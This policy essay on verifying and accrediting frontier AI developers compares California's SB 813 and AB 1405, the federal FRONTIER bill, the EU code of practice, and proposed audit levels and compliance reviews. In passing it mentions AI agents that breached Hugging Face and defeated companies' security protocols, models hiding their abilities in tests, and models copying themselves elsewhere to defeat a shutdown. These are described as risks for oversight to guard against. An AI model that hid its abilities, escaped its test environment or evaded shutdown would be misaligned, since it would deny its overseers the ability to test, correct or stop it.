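| The procedure is adequate | Full plans of the systems and the unredacted risk analysis | A connection missing from the plans |
| Staff follow the procedure | Complete logs, from which the assessor draws a sample, and private interviews | Exceptions and shortcuts |
| The isolation holds | Permission to attack the real environment with a capable model, and all incident records | A leak that nobody at the company has noticed |
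| The model lacks a dangerous ability | The model without its safety filters, time to adapt it to the task, and a view of its internal workings | An ability that the filters block or that the model doesn't show in tests |
| The public uses the version that assessors tested | Records that connect the tested version with the released one | A later change to the model |
| A training run has stopped | Records of the company's computing clusters | Similar work under another name |

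An assessor can check the first claim by reading documents. To check the others, the assessor needs evidence that the developer has no reason to prepare for outsiders. Even detailed access can be too narrow. METR and Redwood Research's detailed analysis of the Hugging Face incident, for instance, covered only one week.

Private interviews only work if employees feel free to talk. CNBC reports that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One, Mikita Balesni, said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, a scheme that relies on interviews needs a written rule on what employees may tell an assessor, and protection for those who follow it.

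More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking developers to give several evaluation groups the same access as the developers' own safety staff. That access would be enough for most of the claims in the table, unless a developer withholds information from its own safety staff.

### Security and trade secrets

Developers can object that every outsider with access is another person whom a thief could bribe or hack. This is a serious objection because nobody can recall a stolen model once copies are circulating. But assessors can check most of the claims in the table without having their own copy of the model. They can work on the developer's machines, under the same security rules as its employees.

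When assessors need to examine a model's internals, they can use a secure enclave, a restricted computing environment that keeps the model inside and releases only approved results. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Carly Tryens, writing for the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes the enclave as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing. An enclave protects the developer better than the assessor, who still has to confirm that it contains the real model and complete records. A developer that approves each analysis in advance can also refuse any that might expose problems.

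An assessor may work for several competing developers and learn trade secrets, such as training methods, that can be worth a great deal to a rival. Financial auditors handle a similar conflict with duties of confidentiality, and an AI scheme could add a waiting period before the same person assesses a rival. But a confidentiality agreement can stop an assessor from publishing criticism, and the letter's signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control. A contract could allow this by listing the technical details that must stay secret and leaving the conclusions to the assessor.

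The developer could then redact the published report, but not the evidence that the assessor and the deciding body see. If the developer and the assessor disagree about whether a passage is a trade secret, the deciding body can read it and decide. If the developer still withholds the evidence for a claim, the assessor should record the claim as unverified, and the deciding body shouldn't count it towards accreditation.

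## Laws and bills on independent verifiers of AI developers

Lawmakers in California and Congress want governments to approve private organizations to examine AI developers. Approval changes little unless developers must use an approved organization and someone must act on a bad report. The California and federal plans differ on both points.

### Private regulators with a public licence

The idea goes back to *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a paper by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are accountable to nobody. In their proposal, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve them. Each AI company must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators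 compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes.

Competition could also reward the most lenient regulator, for the same reasons that applicants shop for lenient assessors. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking results, which works well if the results are visible within a few years, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the government tolerates a 0.1% yearly chance that a developer causes a catastrophe, and a lax regulator lets each of its five clients run a 1% yearly chance. On average, about 20 years would pass before a catastrophe exposed the regulator. The government would therefore have to judge private regulators by their methods or recheck their work, and would need much of the expertise it had hoped to get from them.

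### How California's SB 813 changed

SB 813 was originally close to this approach. Under the 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and decertify any that stopped meeting the bodies' standards. Certification would have given developers some protection against lawsuits over injuries, which was the main reason to seek it.

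In January 2026 an amended version of the bill put a new state commission in charge of overseeing certification. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version with two levels of standard. The lower level was for AI systems that met California's legal requirements, and the higher level was for those that substantially exceeded them. Auditors able to judge the higher level would have become independent verification organizations, which the committee called "super-auditors". Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, sponsored the bill.

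The act that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for verifiers and a procedure for applying by 1 January 2028. It has no commission, certificates or levels. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the final text below a summary that still describes the commission.

An applicant must document its qualifications and propose the benchmarks and methods it would use. The agency must consider whether the applicant employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses. The agency must also write a procedure for suspending or ending a designation. The grounds to consider include misrepresentation, poor record-keeping, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity.

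These provisions all concern the verifiers. The act expressly doesn't require any developer to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. A verifier can examine a developer and write a report, but the act doesn't provide for anyone to then pass or fail the developer, set a deadline for fixing problems or set a date when a good result expires. California has kept government approval of assessors but dropped the accreditation of developers. Approval no longer lasts for a fixed three years, so a verifier keeps its designation until the agency acts against it, unless the agency sets an expiry date.

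The act also leaves the state poorly informed. Each verifier must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its standards, methods and any changes in its funding or governance, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company. A verifier that discovered a serious leak in a developer's test environment would have no duty under SB 813 to tell anyone but its client.

### Evidence in court and payment by the client

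If someone sues claiming that an AI system harmed them, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the act is still "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Such claims are already reaching court. CalMatters reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over cyberattacks by its agents.

The clause refers to whether an audit was performed, not to its result. A developer could tell a jury that it had hired a verifier even if it ignored all of the verifier's recommendations, although the other side would presumably ask to see the report. This is still a better rule than the protection in the first version. If a certificate shields a company from liability, the company has more reason to choose a lenient certifier, whereas a court that weighs the audit itself can give a weak one little credit.

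The act lets a verifier charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates but forbids fees that depend on the result. A verifier could still feel pressure to report favorably so that the company renews its contract the next year.

Assessments of AI also have costs beyond staff time. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to an OpenAI model, which OpenAI provided free. The model was from the same family as one that took part in the attack. OpenAI's help let a nonprofit afford a large investigation, and nothing suggests that it came with conditions on the findings. But a developer can decline to donate access next time, and a model may fail to detect kinds of behaviour that it shares with others in its family. California's criteria will have to cover donated access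 and similar help as well as fees.

Supporters can reasonably call SB 813 a first step. Requiring audits before any qualified auditors existed would push developers towards whoever was available, while publishing criteria first gives new organizations a standard to work towards. But verifiers also need customers, and a developer that would fail verification has little reason to hire one.

### The auditor registry

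Newsom signed a companion act, AB 1405, the same month. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), the act creates a state registry for AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. In an early version, the minimum standards applied to AI audits carried out under any state statute, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

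The registry is for auditors who check whether an AI system complies with state law, while a designation under SB 813 recognizes expertise in assessing risk. A registered auditor could be competent to check a hiring program for legal compliance without knowing how to test whether a model can escape from its environment.

For now, neither act gives verifiers much business with frontier developers, because SB 53, the state's main law on those developers, doesn't require outside audits. The independence rules would matter much more if the legislature made audits compulsory, because they would then apply to assessments that companies can't refuse.

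### The September order

Nine days after signing SB 813, California Governor Gavin Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) to speed up its implementation. The order cites incidents in which AI agents worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security protocols. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agency must publish its application requirements and criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, eight months earlier than the act requires, and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027.

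The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on making the system stronger. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch* (2026) lists four possible changes to state law:

- A designated verifier would work on site at each frontier developer and carry out regular audits.
- The safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file with the state would need outside verification.
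- Developers would need an emergency shutdown mechanism, or "kill switch", and a verifier would keep checking that it works.
- Developers would have to report more kinds of loss of control, including incidents like the Hugging Face attack.

Verifying the filings would close a gap in SB 53, under which developers publish accounts of their own safety. But the proposal refers to standards that a verifier deems adequate. If each verifier could choose its own standards, a developer could look for a verifier with lenient ones.

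### What the November report recommends

The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, avoids that problem by having the state set the standards. The Government Operations Agency prepared it with the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Hadfield. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment.

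Under the proposal described in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would write baseline standards, and licensed verifiers would turn them into test procedures, assess developers continuously and give state regulators their unredacted findings. This is a stricter version of the regulatory market. Private verifiers could still compete on methods, but a developer couldn't keep a bad result from the government by hiring one that would withhold it.

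The state could also revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or lacked technical expertise. According to CalMatters, the report recommends only that California consider having officials assign assessments to verifiers. That leaves an important question open, because random assignment was part of the package that sharply reduced false reports in the Gujarat experiment. Developers would still pay the fees. The report proposes a surcharge on them, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing project, so it wouldn't make verifiers less dependent on their clients.

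The most important change may be to the burden of proof. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode that supports the plan, explains that developers would have to prove they comply with the standards. If a developer couldn't, a court could bar it from developing models further until it proved compliance. Usually a state has to prove that a company broke the law, so missing records help the company. Under this rule they would count against it, as they do when an applicant for accreditation can't produce evidence.

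A court with this power would come close to being the deciding body of an accreditation system. Judges are harder for a governor to replace than agency staff, and a developer could contest the evidence in court. But courts are slow, and they would depend heavily on the verifier's account of technical questions. For this arrangement to work well, the law would need to specify what a developer may continue doing while the case is pending, because a developer that could keep training throughout a two-year lawsuit would have little to fear from losing it.

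### Shutdown powers

According to UA.News, the report also proposes an emergency power to halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The developer could then ask a court to suspend the order. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger had passed. The emergency services office would investigate afterwards and update its guidance.

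CalMatters reports that the power is meant for cases where companies refuse to contain a system themselves. Developers would also have to show beforehand that they can shut their models down. Wiblin adds that they would have to test how a shutdown could fail, for example because the model had copied itself elsewhere. An accreditor should require this kind of effectiveness test anyway, because a shutdown order is of little use if nobody can carry it out.

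Other recommendations would give verifiers better evidence. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would also report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems that do AI research, and the state could cap that share. Enforcing the cap would require a clear definition of AI research, since a company could otherwise avoid the cap by relabeling the work.

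The report considers only catastrophic risks and, as CalMatters notes, doesn't explore discrimination, job losses or harm to children's mental health. Its coauthors argue that credentialed auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to assess other harms later. That may be true of rules on access and independence, but testing whether a model discriminates needs different experts, so the state would have to license more than one kind of verifier.

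### Whether the recommendations become law

None of this is binding. The California legislature returns on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin points out that when Becerra welcomed the report, he also mentioned standards and independent verification, but not the cap on AI research by AI. Anthropic's chief global affairs officer called the report encouraging on independent evaluation but did not endorse every recommendation.

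By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. A company that finished new models as fast as Anthropic did in late 2026 could complete about ten more before then. The legislature could make the law effective immediately with a two-thirds majority in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats, but Wiblin expects that threshold to make the strongest provisions harder to pass. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority and would take effect about three months after the session ended.

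Companies might also sue. Wiblin thinks they would most likely argue that the law restricts free speech, that California is regulating conduct beyond its borders, and that the shutdown power denies them due process. A right to court review soon after a shutdown partly answers the due process objection. The shortage of qualified assessors is also a practical constraint.

A proposed Californian ballot measure comes closer to ordinary accreditation than SB 813 or the November report, because it has a deciding body, several possible outcomes and a fixed period. According to the California Legislative Analyst's Office, a state commission would review developers' protection plans and issue, modify or revoke certifications every year. The commission could also briefly delay an expansion of an AI system's capabilities in limited circumstances. Its criteria would be "demonstrated best practices",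 so the standard would rise whenever one company improved. But the best current practice may still be inadequate, and a company could meet the standard by matching its competitors.

### The federal FRONTIER bill

The most detailed plan is in the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It sorts developers into three groups. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large frontier developer, those thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. The last group probably includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

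Financial thresholds are an imperfect way to identify dangerous models. A small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would have to publish a report on it but wouldn't need an audit. The official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

Every large frontier developer would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and hire a third-party auditor each year to check its compliance. The developer and the auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. The auditor would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

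This audit would check only compliance, so its value would depend on what the developer had promised. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but a developer whose framework exceeded them could weaken it to that minimum and still pass the next audit, provided it published a justification within 30 days of a significant change. This auditor would also need no licence.

### Judging whether a framework is adequate

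Very large frontier developers would also have to retain a licensed verifier to assess continuously whether their framework, governance, monitoring and risk reduction were adequate. The assessment would cover models that the developer uses only internally. Refusing access could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, and the verifier would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report.

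Risk reduction is "adequate" if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. For example, a model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 5% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster has an expected loss of $50 billion, so on a simple reading its safeguards would be adequate. If its expected benefits were only $40 billion, the same safeguards would be inadequate.

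Assessors who are good at breaking out of test environments have no particular skill at forecasting a model's economic value, and the developer would be the obvious source of that forecast. The definition would also let a company justify weak isolation by making its model more useful. A government does have to weigh benefits against risks at some point, but a public official could do that. A verifier could report more reliably on how likely the isolation is to fail.

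The bill's timetable for reports suits AI much better than a three-year certificate would. A verifier would have to report at least every six months and decide whether the risks called for more frequent reports. If new information or a change to the model meant that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, to reproduce earlier findings or check repairs. These assessments would resemble Medicare's rechecks of accredited hospitals, though the bill doesn't require the Under Secretary to order any.

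### Who acts on a bad finding

Suppose the verifier finds that a very large developer's test environments leak through a contractor's server. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften the findings first. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By day 30 the developer must send the Under Secretary a further report that includes this opinion.

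The system works quickly if the developer plans a proper repair, but the next step is much less clear if it refuses. The developer can be fined for not hiring a verifier, withholding evidence, missing a reporting deadline or misrepresenting the facts, but the list of fines doesn't include rejecting the verifier's advice. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which could fill the gap or leave most of it open.

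The strongest remedy is an emergency order. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. An order could cover only part of the work, or apply only while certain safeguards were missing. It would have to state the criteria for lifting it and any repair that would remove the risk. Unless it provided otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model, so a developer couldn't avoid it by slightly retraining and renaming the model.

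These orders resemble the limitation that an accreditor might attach to a condition, but they require an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines that as a present or impending risk that is foreseeable and material. A Secretary could read those words broadly, but one who was cautious about issuing orders might wait until disaster was close. The developer in the leaking server example might then carry on for months with a known fault that was serious but not urgent. A power to impose ordinary conditions with deadlines would suit such cases better.

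The bill gives the final decision to the Secretary, a political appointee. The Secretary would have to give written reasons and consult the Under Secretary, whom the Secretary also appoints, but wouldn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. A technical assessment would be required only if the Secretary had already published methods relevant to the case, so the Secretary could avoid one by publishing none. Recognition of ACICS, a college accreditor, changed with each administration, which is a good reason to want more protection than this.

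State attorneys general who opted in would receive the verifiers' reports and could sue for fines, so a federal administration couldn't easily ignore every violation. They could also punish a company for hiding records from its verifier, but only the Secretary would have the emergency power.

### Licensing the verifiers

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan that covered its methods, its staff and how it would keep up with new technology. The licensing provisions set no end date. Instead they list findings that would require the Under Secretary to revoke a licence:

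- The verifier's plan is materially misleading, or the verifier departs from it in a way that impairs its work.
- A change compromises its independence.
- New technology has made its methods obsolete.
- It fails to meet its legal obligations.
- Models that it verified turn out not to have acceptable risk reduction.

A verifier can defend itself against the last finding by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the developer didn't carry it out. This gives it a strong reason to report faults, since it could lose its whole business if it doesn't. But it also has a reason to report even trivial faults, and the Under Secretary may struggle to find the important recommendations in a long list.

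The threat of losing a licence has to be verifiers' main reason to be careful, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The exception is wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, a small nonprofit might refuse to assess any developer, since one claim could exceed everything it owned. But the protection also means that a merely careless verifier wouldn't have to compensate anyone. A cap on damages or compulsory insurance instead would leave verifiers some financial reason to be careful.

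The developer would still choose its verifier. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest and funding, and the congressional watchdog GAO would report every year on whether the verification market was competitive and independent. Even with these measures, verifiers would depend on a few very large customers.

The first report might not arrive until two years after enactment, even if a suitable licence were issued as soon as the licensing rules were written. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write those rules. Developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to retain a verifier, and the verifier would have up to six months to report.

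The bill isn't law, and it will have to be reintroduced if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027. *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that Democrats take over the majority that month. Wiblin thinks there aren't yet enough votes to override a presidential veto of strict AI rules. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and promised to introduce AI safety legislation there, according to CalMatters. The FRONTIER bill's text could therefore be a starting point for later legislation even if this version fails.

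### External evaluation in the European Union

The EU has taken a narrower approach with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign the code can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, including the extra duties for the most capable ones. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the most capable models for systemic risks, in addition to the developers' own tests.

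There are two main exceptions. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the new model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also go ahead without the evaluation if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is practical while evaluators are scarce, but it lets the shortage weaken the check and gives the developer no urgent reason to help end the shortage.

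Under the code, external evaluation serves mainly as evidence for the developer's own decision. The European Commission's AI Office supervises that decision and can evaluate models itself, but no outside body accredits the company. Each external evaluation also covers one model, not the company's whole safety process.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | Criteria | Possible outcomes | Period | Who decides | Who chooses and pays the assessor |
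|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813, as signed | State criteria for verifiers, but none for developers | Designation, suspension or termination of the verifier | No fixed term; verifiers report yearly | Government Operations Agency, about verifiers only | The developer, if it wants an assessment |
| Californian recommendations, November 2026 | State standards for safety, security and transparency | Findings sent to the state, court-ordered conditions, emergency shutdown | Continuous assessment | State officials and courts | The developer pays; the state might assign the verifier |
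| FRONTIER bill, compliance audit | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | A report on compliance, with fines for violations | Every year | Courts, if a federal or state attorney general sues | The developer |
| FRONTIER bill, licensed assessment | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Recommendations, an opinion on the response, and emergency orders | At least every six months | The Secretary of Commerce, in emergencies | The developer, from licensed verifiers |
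| EU code of practice | The code's requirements for evaluating systemic risks | Evidence for the decision to release a model | For each model, with exceptions | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | The developer |

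## Voluntary audits and certificates for AI developers

AI developers can let outsiders examine them without a law requiring it. Researchers have published two detailed designs for voluntary checks, the largest companies have made several pledges, and certifiers already sell certificates. Some of these checks could be very thorough, but a check amounts to accreditation only if someone outside the company can refuse a pass, attach conditions to it or withdraw it.

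### What a frontier audit would cover

Brundage and colleagues published the most ambitious design in January 2026. In a frontier AI audit, as they define it, the auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep, secure access to information that the public can't see, so testing only the public version of a chatbot doesn't count as an audit under this definition.

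An audit would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction to AI. It would examine the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one part and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make it:

- The auditor examines the flagship product, while an internal research model with broader permissions poses more risk.
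- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so the tested system is no longer the one in use.
- Each component is safe alone, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when software lets it carry out a long series of actions.
- The public service is secure, but the computers that store the model are not. Someone who steals the model can run it without any of the company's filters.

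Even a flawless audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered the internal research model that was the main cause of the Hugging Face breach.

To avoid these errors, auditors would examine models and systems, computing hardware, and governance, meaning who makes safety decisions and under what pressures. Hardware matters partly because training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so a company that can't account for some of its computing may have hidden a training run or lost track of its own work.

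### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) describes how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. It is not a grade for the developer, since a thorough audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The costs below are estimates that Brundage and colleagues call highly uncertain, and the last column gives their expectations in January 2026.

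| Level | Duration | Main access | Who audits | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | One organization or a small team | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents and staff interviews | Accredited organizations, with specialists if needed | $1 million or more | By mid-2026 |
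| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of every model, training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several accredited auditors, whom the developer doesn't pay | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus hardware inspections and visits at short notice | Independent teams, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

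At AAL-1, auditors test one system and rely on the company's own statements for most other things. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. This is useful, but it gives little information about the rest of the company. If one of the developer's test environments leaked through a contractor's server, the auditors would probably never look at it.

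AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, check whether staff followed the rules for a release, and look for signs that a model is hiding its abilities. They also confirm that the model they examined is the one the public uses. These checks can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results. But the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they would find the leaking server only if they happened to sample that environment.

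At AAL-3, the audit covers everything the company does, and auditors review major decisions as the company makes them. They should catch most attempts at concealment, including any undisclosed large training run. They still have to trust their monitoring equipment, and at least one auditor has to be honest and competent.

AAL-4 would have to work even against a rich company determined to cheat. The idea comes partly from arms control. Brundage and colleagues suggest that such audits might one day verify a US-China agreement on AI safety. Auditors would take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering, and whistleblowers could earn rewards for reporting computing power that the company hadn't accounted for.

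The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It suggests that the second group could be, for example, companies that have produced a system in the past year that was less than three months behind the best. It does not specify which developers should eventually reach the two higher levels.

The estimate for AAL-1 may already be too low. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to an AI model, not counting salaries. Even so, finding qualified auditors and companies willing to let them in is probably a bigger obstacle than cost. A company that spends $10 billion on AI development over three years could pay for a $5 million audit every year with 0.15% of that budget.

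A single level can also hide an audit's particular strengths and weaknesses. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, long enough for AAL-2, but it investigated only one question, while AAL-2 covers company practices broadly. A report would be harder to misread if it listed duration, access and breadth separately instead of giving only the level.

### How long the findings last and what follows from them

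Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, and respond to training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. If a condition behind a finding changed materially, the finding would lapse or drop a level until somebody reviewed it. Developers adjust their systems constantly, but the field still has no agreed way to decide how large a change must be to count as material.

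The audit ends with a report that gives the scope, assurance level, conclusions, reasoning and any recommendations. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal. The company can often fix problems before publication, so most published conclusions would probably be favourable.

Under this design, a finding can therefore be withdrawn, but nobody is responsible for refusing a developer a pass or setting it a deadline. The proposed "auditor of auditors" could revoke an auditor's credentials, which would protect the quality of audits but would not decide anything about the developer. The paper acknowledges that current law contains few substantive safety standards. Until that changes, auditors will often have to measure a company against its own policies.

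### Compliance reviews of safety frameworks

A narrower check would cover only whether a developer follows its own safety framework. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) break the design of such a review into six questions and offer three sets of answers. Several of these researchers, including Brundage, also worked on the audit proposal.

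| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who conducts the review? | One of the Big Four accounting firms | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in several fields |
| What evidence do they use? | High-level sources, such as organization charts and board minutes | Also written procedures, internal reports and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
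| How do they assess compliance? | Against the framework's own wording | Against a short list of controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for customers, industry bodies and governments | A summary, with details for those same groups |
| What if the company falls short? | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in more key areas |
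| When does the review happen? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

A company could carry out the minimalist package without learning or revealing much. It could choose a quiet month, show its organization chart to accountants who know little about AI, announce that a review had taken place and change nothing. Homewood and colleagues recognize these weaknesses and warn that companies might schedule reviews only when the result is likely to be good. They present the package as an option for a company that prioritizes flexibility and low cost. A modest first review might make staff less nervous about a stricter second one, but the package does not require a second one.

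Frameworks contain promises that are too vague to check, and the lists of controls in the other packages help with this problem. Suppose a company promises that a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough, will stay accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues translate this into five controls that a reviewer can mark "yes" or "no", including two named people who monitor the safety case and a quarterly review of possible threats. The controls make the promise much easier to test, but a reviewer could mark all five "yes" while the safety case was wrong, if the two people lacked the expertise to notice.

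The company, or a firm it hires, also writes the controls that the reviewer later tests. If it turned the commitment "we will isolate models during cyber tests" into the control "an engineer signs a form before each test", it could pass even if the test environment wasn't isolated. Reviewers should therefore judge whether the controls fairly reflect the framework's commitments before testing them.

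Homewood and colleagues also consider grading each process on a five-step scale of maturity, from improvised to best in class. This would show how well a process works, not only whether it exists. None of the three packages includes this grading, because the company would have to define several levels for every process, whereas a compliance review needs only one.

The comprehensive package is a serious check because the reviewer could read system logs, watch staff at work and run tests, and would have a good chance of noticing if engineers regularly skipped a step. The company would also decide beforehand which releases or training runs to delay if it failed in a key area, which comes close to accreditation with conditions.

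But the company keeps the final decision. It chooses the key areas, and it may first consider whether it agrees with the reviewer's findings. Homewood and colleagues also warn that a company in a hurry to resume work might make inadequate repairs. The company could give the review more force by promising in advance to stay paused until the reviewer had confirmed the repair, so that it couldn't quietly overrule the reviewer.

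### What developers have accepted

In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, described how its members use outside assessors. It said these assessments can complement internal safety processes and corporate governance but don't replace them. It listed three functions. Assessors can confirm a developer's findings by repeating its tests or checking the reasoning behind its conclusions. They can test robustness with their own methods, for instance by trying to break through a model's safeguards. They can also supplement the developer's work with expertise or staff it lacks.

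Confirmation can be very useful when a developer reports that a model is just below a danger threshold, because a small scoring error could change the result. Robustness work can reveal problems that the developer never thought to test for. Supplementation may improve the developer's tests, but it isn't an independent check. A biologist who designs a test under the developer's direction is doing first-party work in the ISO sense. A developer could therefore truthfully report that it had used outside experts even if none of them had assessed its safety claims.

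The Forum is right that outsiders can't replace internal safety work, since an assessor who leaves after three weeks can't keep monitoring the company's systems. But this doesn't settle who should prevail when the assessor and the company disagree. The Forum describes its members' practices without prescribing any, and those members differ in their aims and methods. It also notes that results are hard to compare because technical standards for testing frontier capabilities are lacking. Each developer chooses the assessor, the timing and the depth of the work, and decides what to publish and how to respond. The Forum's position expressly excludes audits and regulatory compliance, so it provides for nothing, such as a certificate, that an outsider could refuse or withdraw.

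In September 2026, developers promised evaluators more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to working with embedded evaluators, which it has since begun doing. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported that month.

Because these evaluators have access similar to employees', they might hear an engineer complain about the contractor's server months before anyone wrote it down. For such a finding to have an effect, they also need a standard to judge the server against, freedom to publish, protection from being replaced by someone friendlier to the company, and a body to which they can send findings the company rejects. If they can only advise, the company can ignore their advice and continue training.

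### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 goes beyond access, because it also covers what a company does with an auditor's findings. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

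1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

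This arrangement has two strengths. It covers training, so models that are never released to the public are still in scope. The outside auditor also reports to directors, so managers can't easily hide a finding about their own controls.

The accord leaves important details open. It names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. It leaves the companies to develop standards together, and each can hire its own auditor. The four layers require reports to the board committee but not to the public, so outsiders might never learn that an auditor had found a serious fault.

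Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticizes the accord for not defining who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, one might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was testing. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business from some of the remedies she proposes, such as minimum qualifications for assessors. Her criticism still holds, because anyone can check that the four layers don't define these terms.

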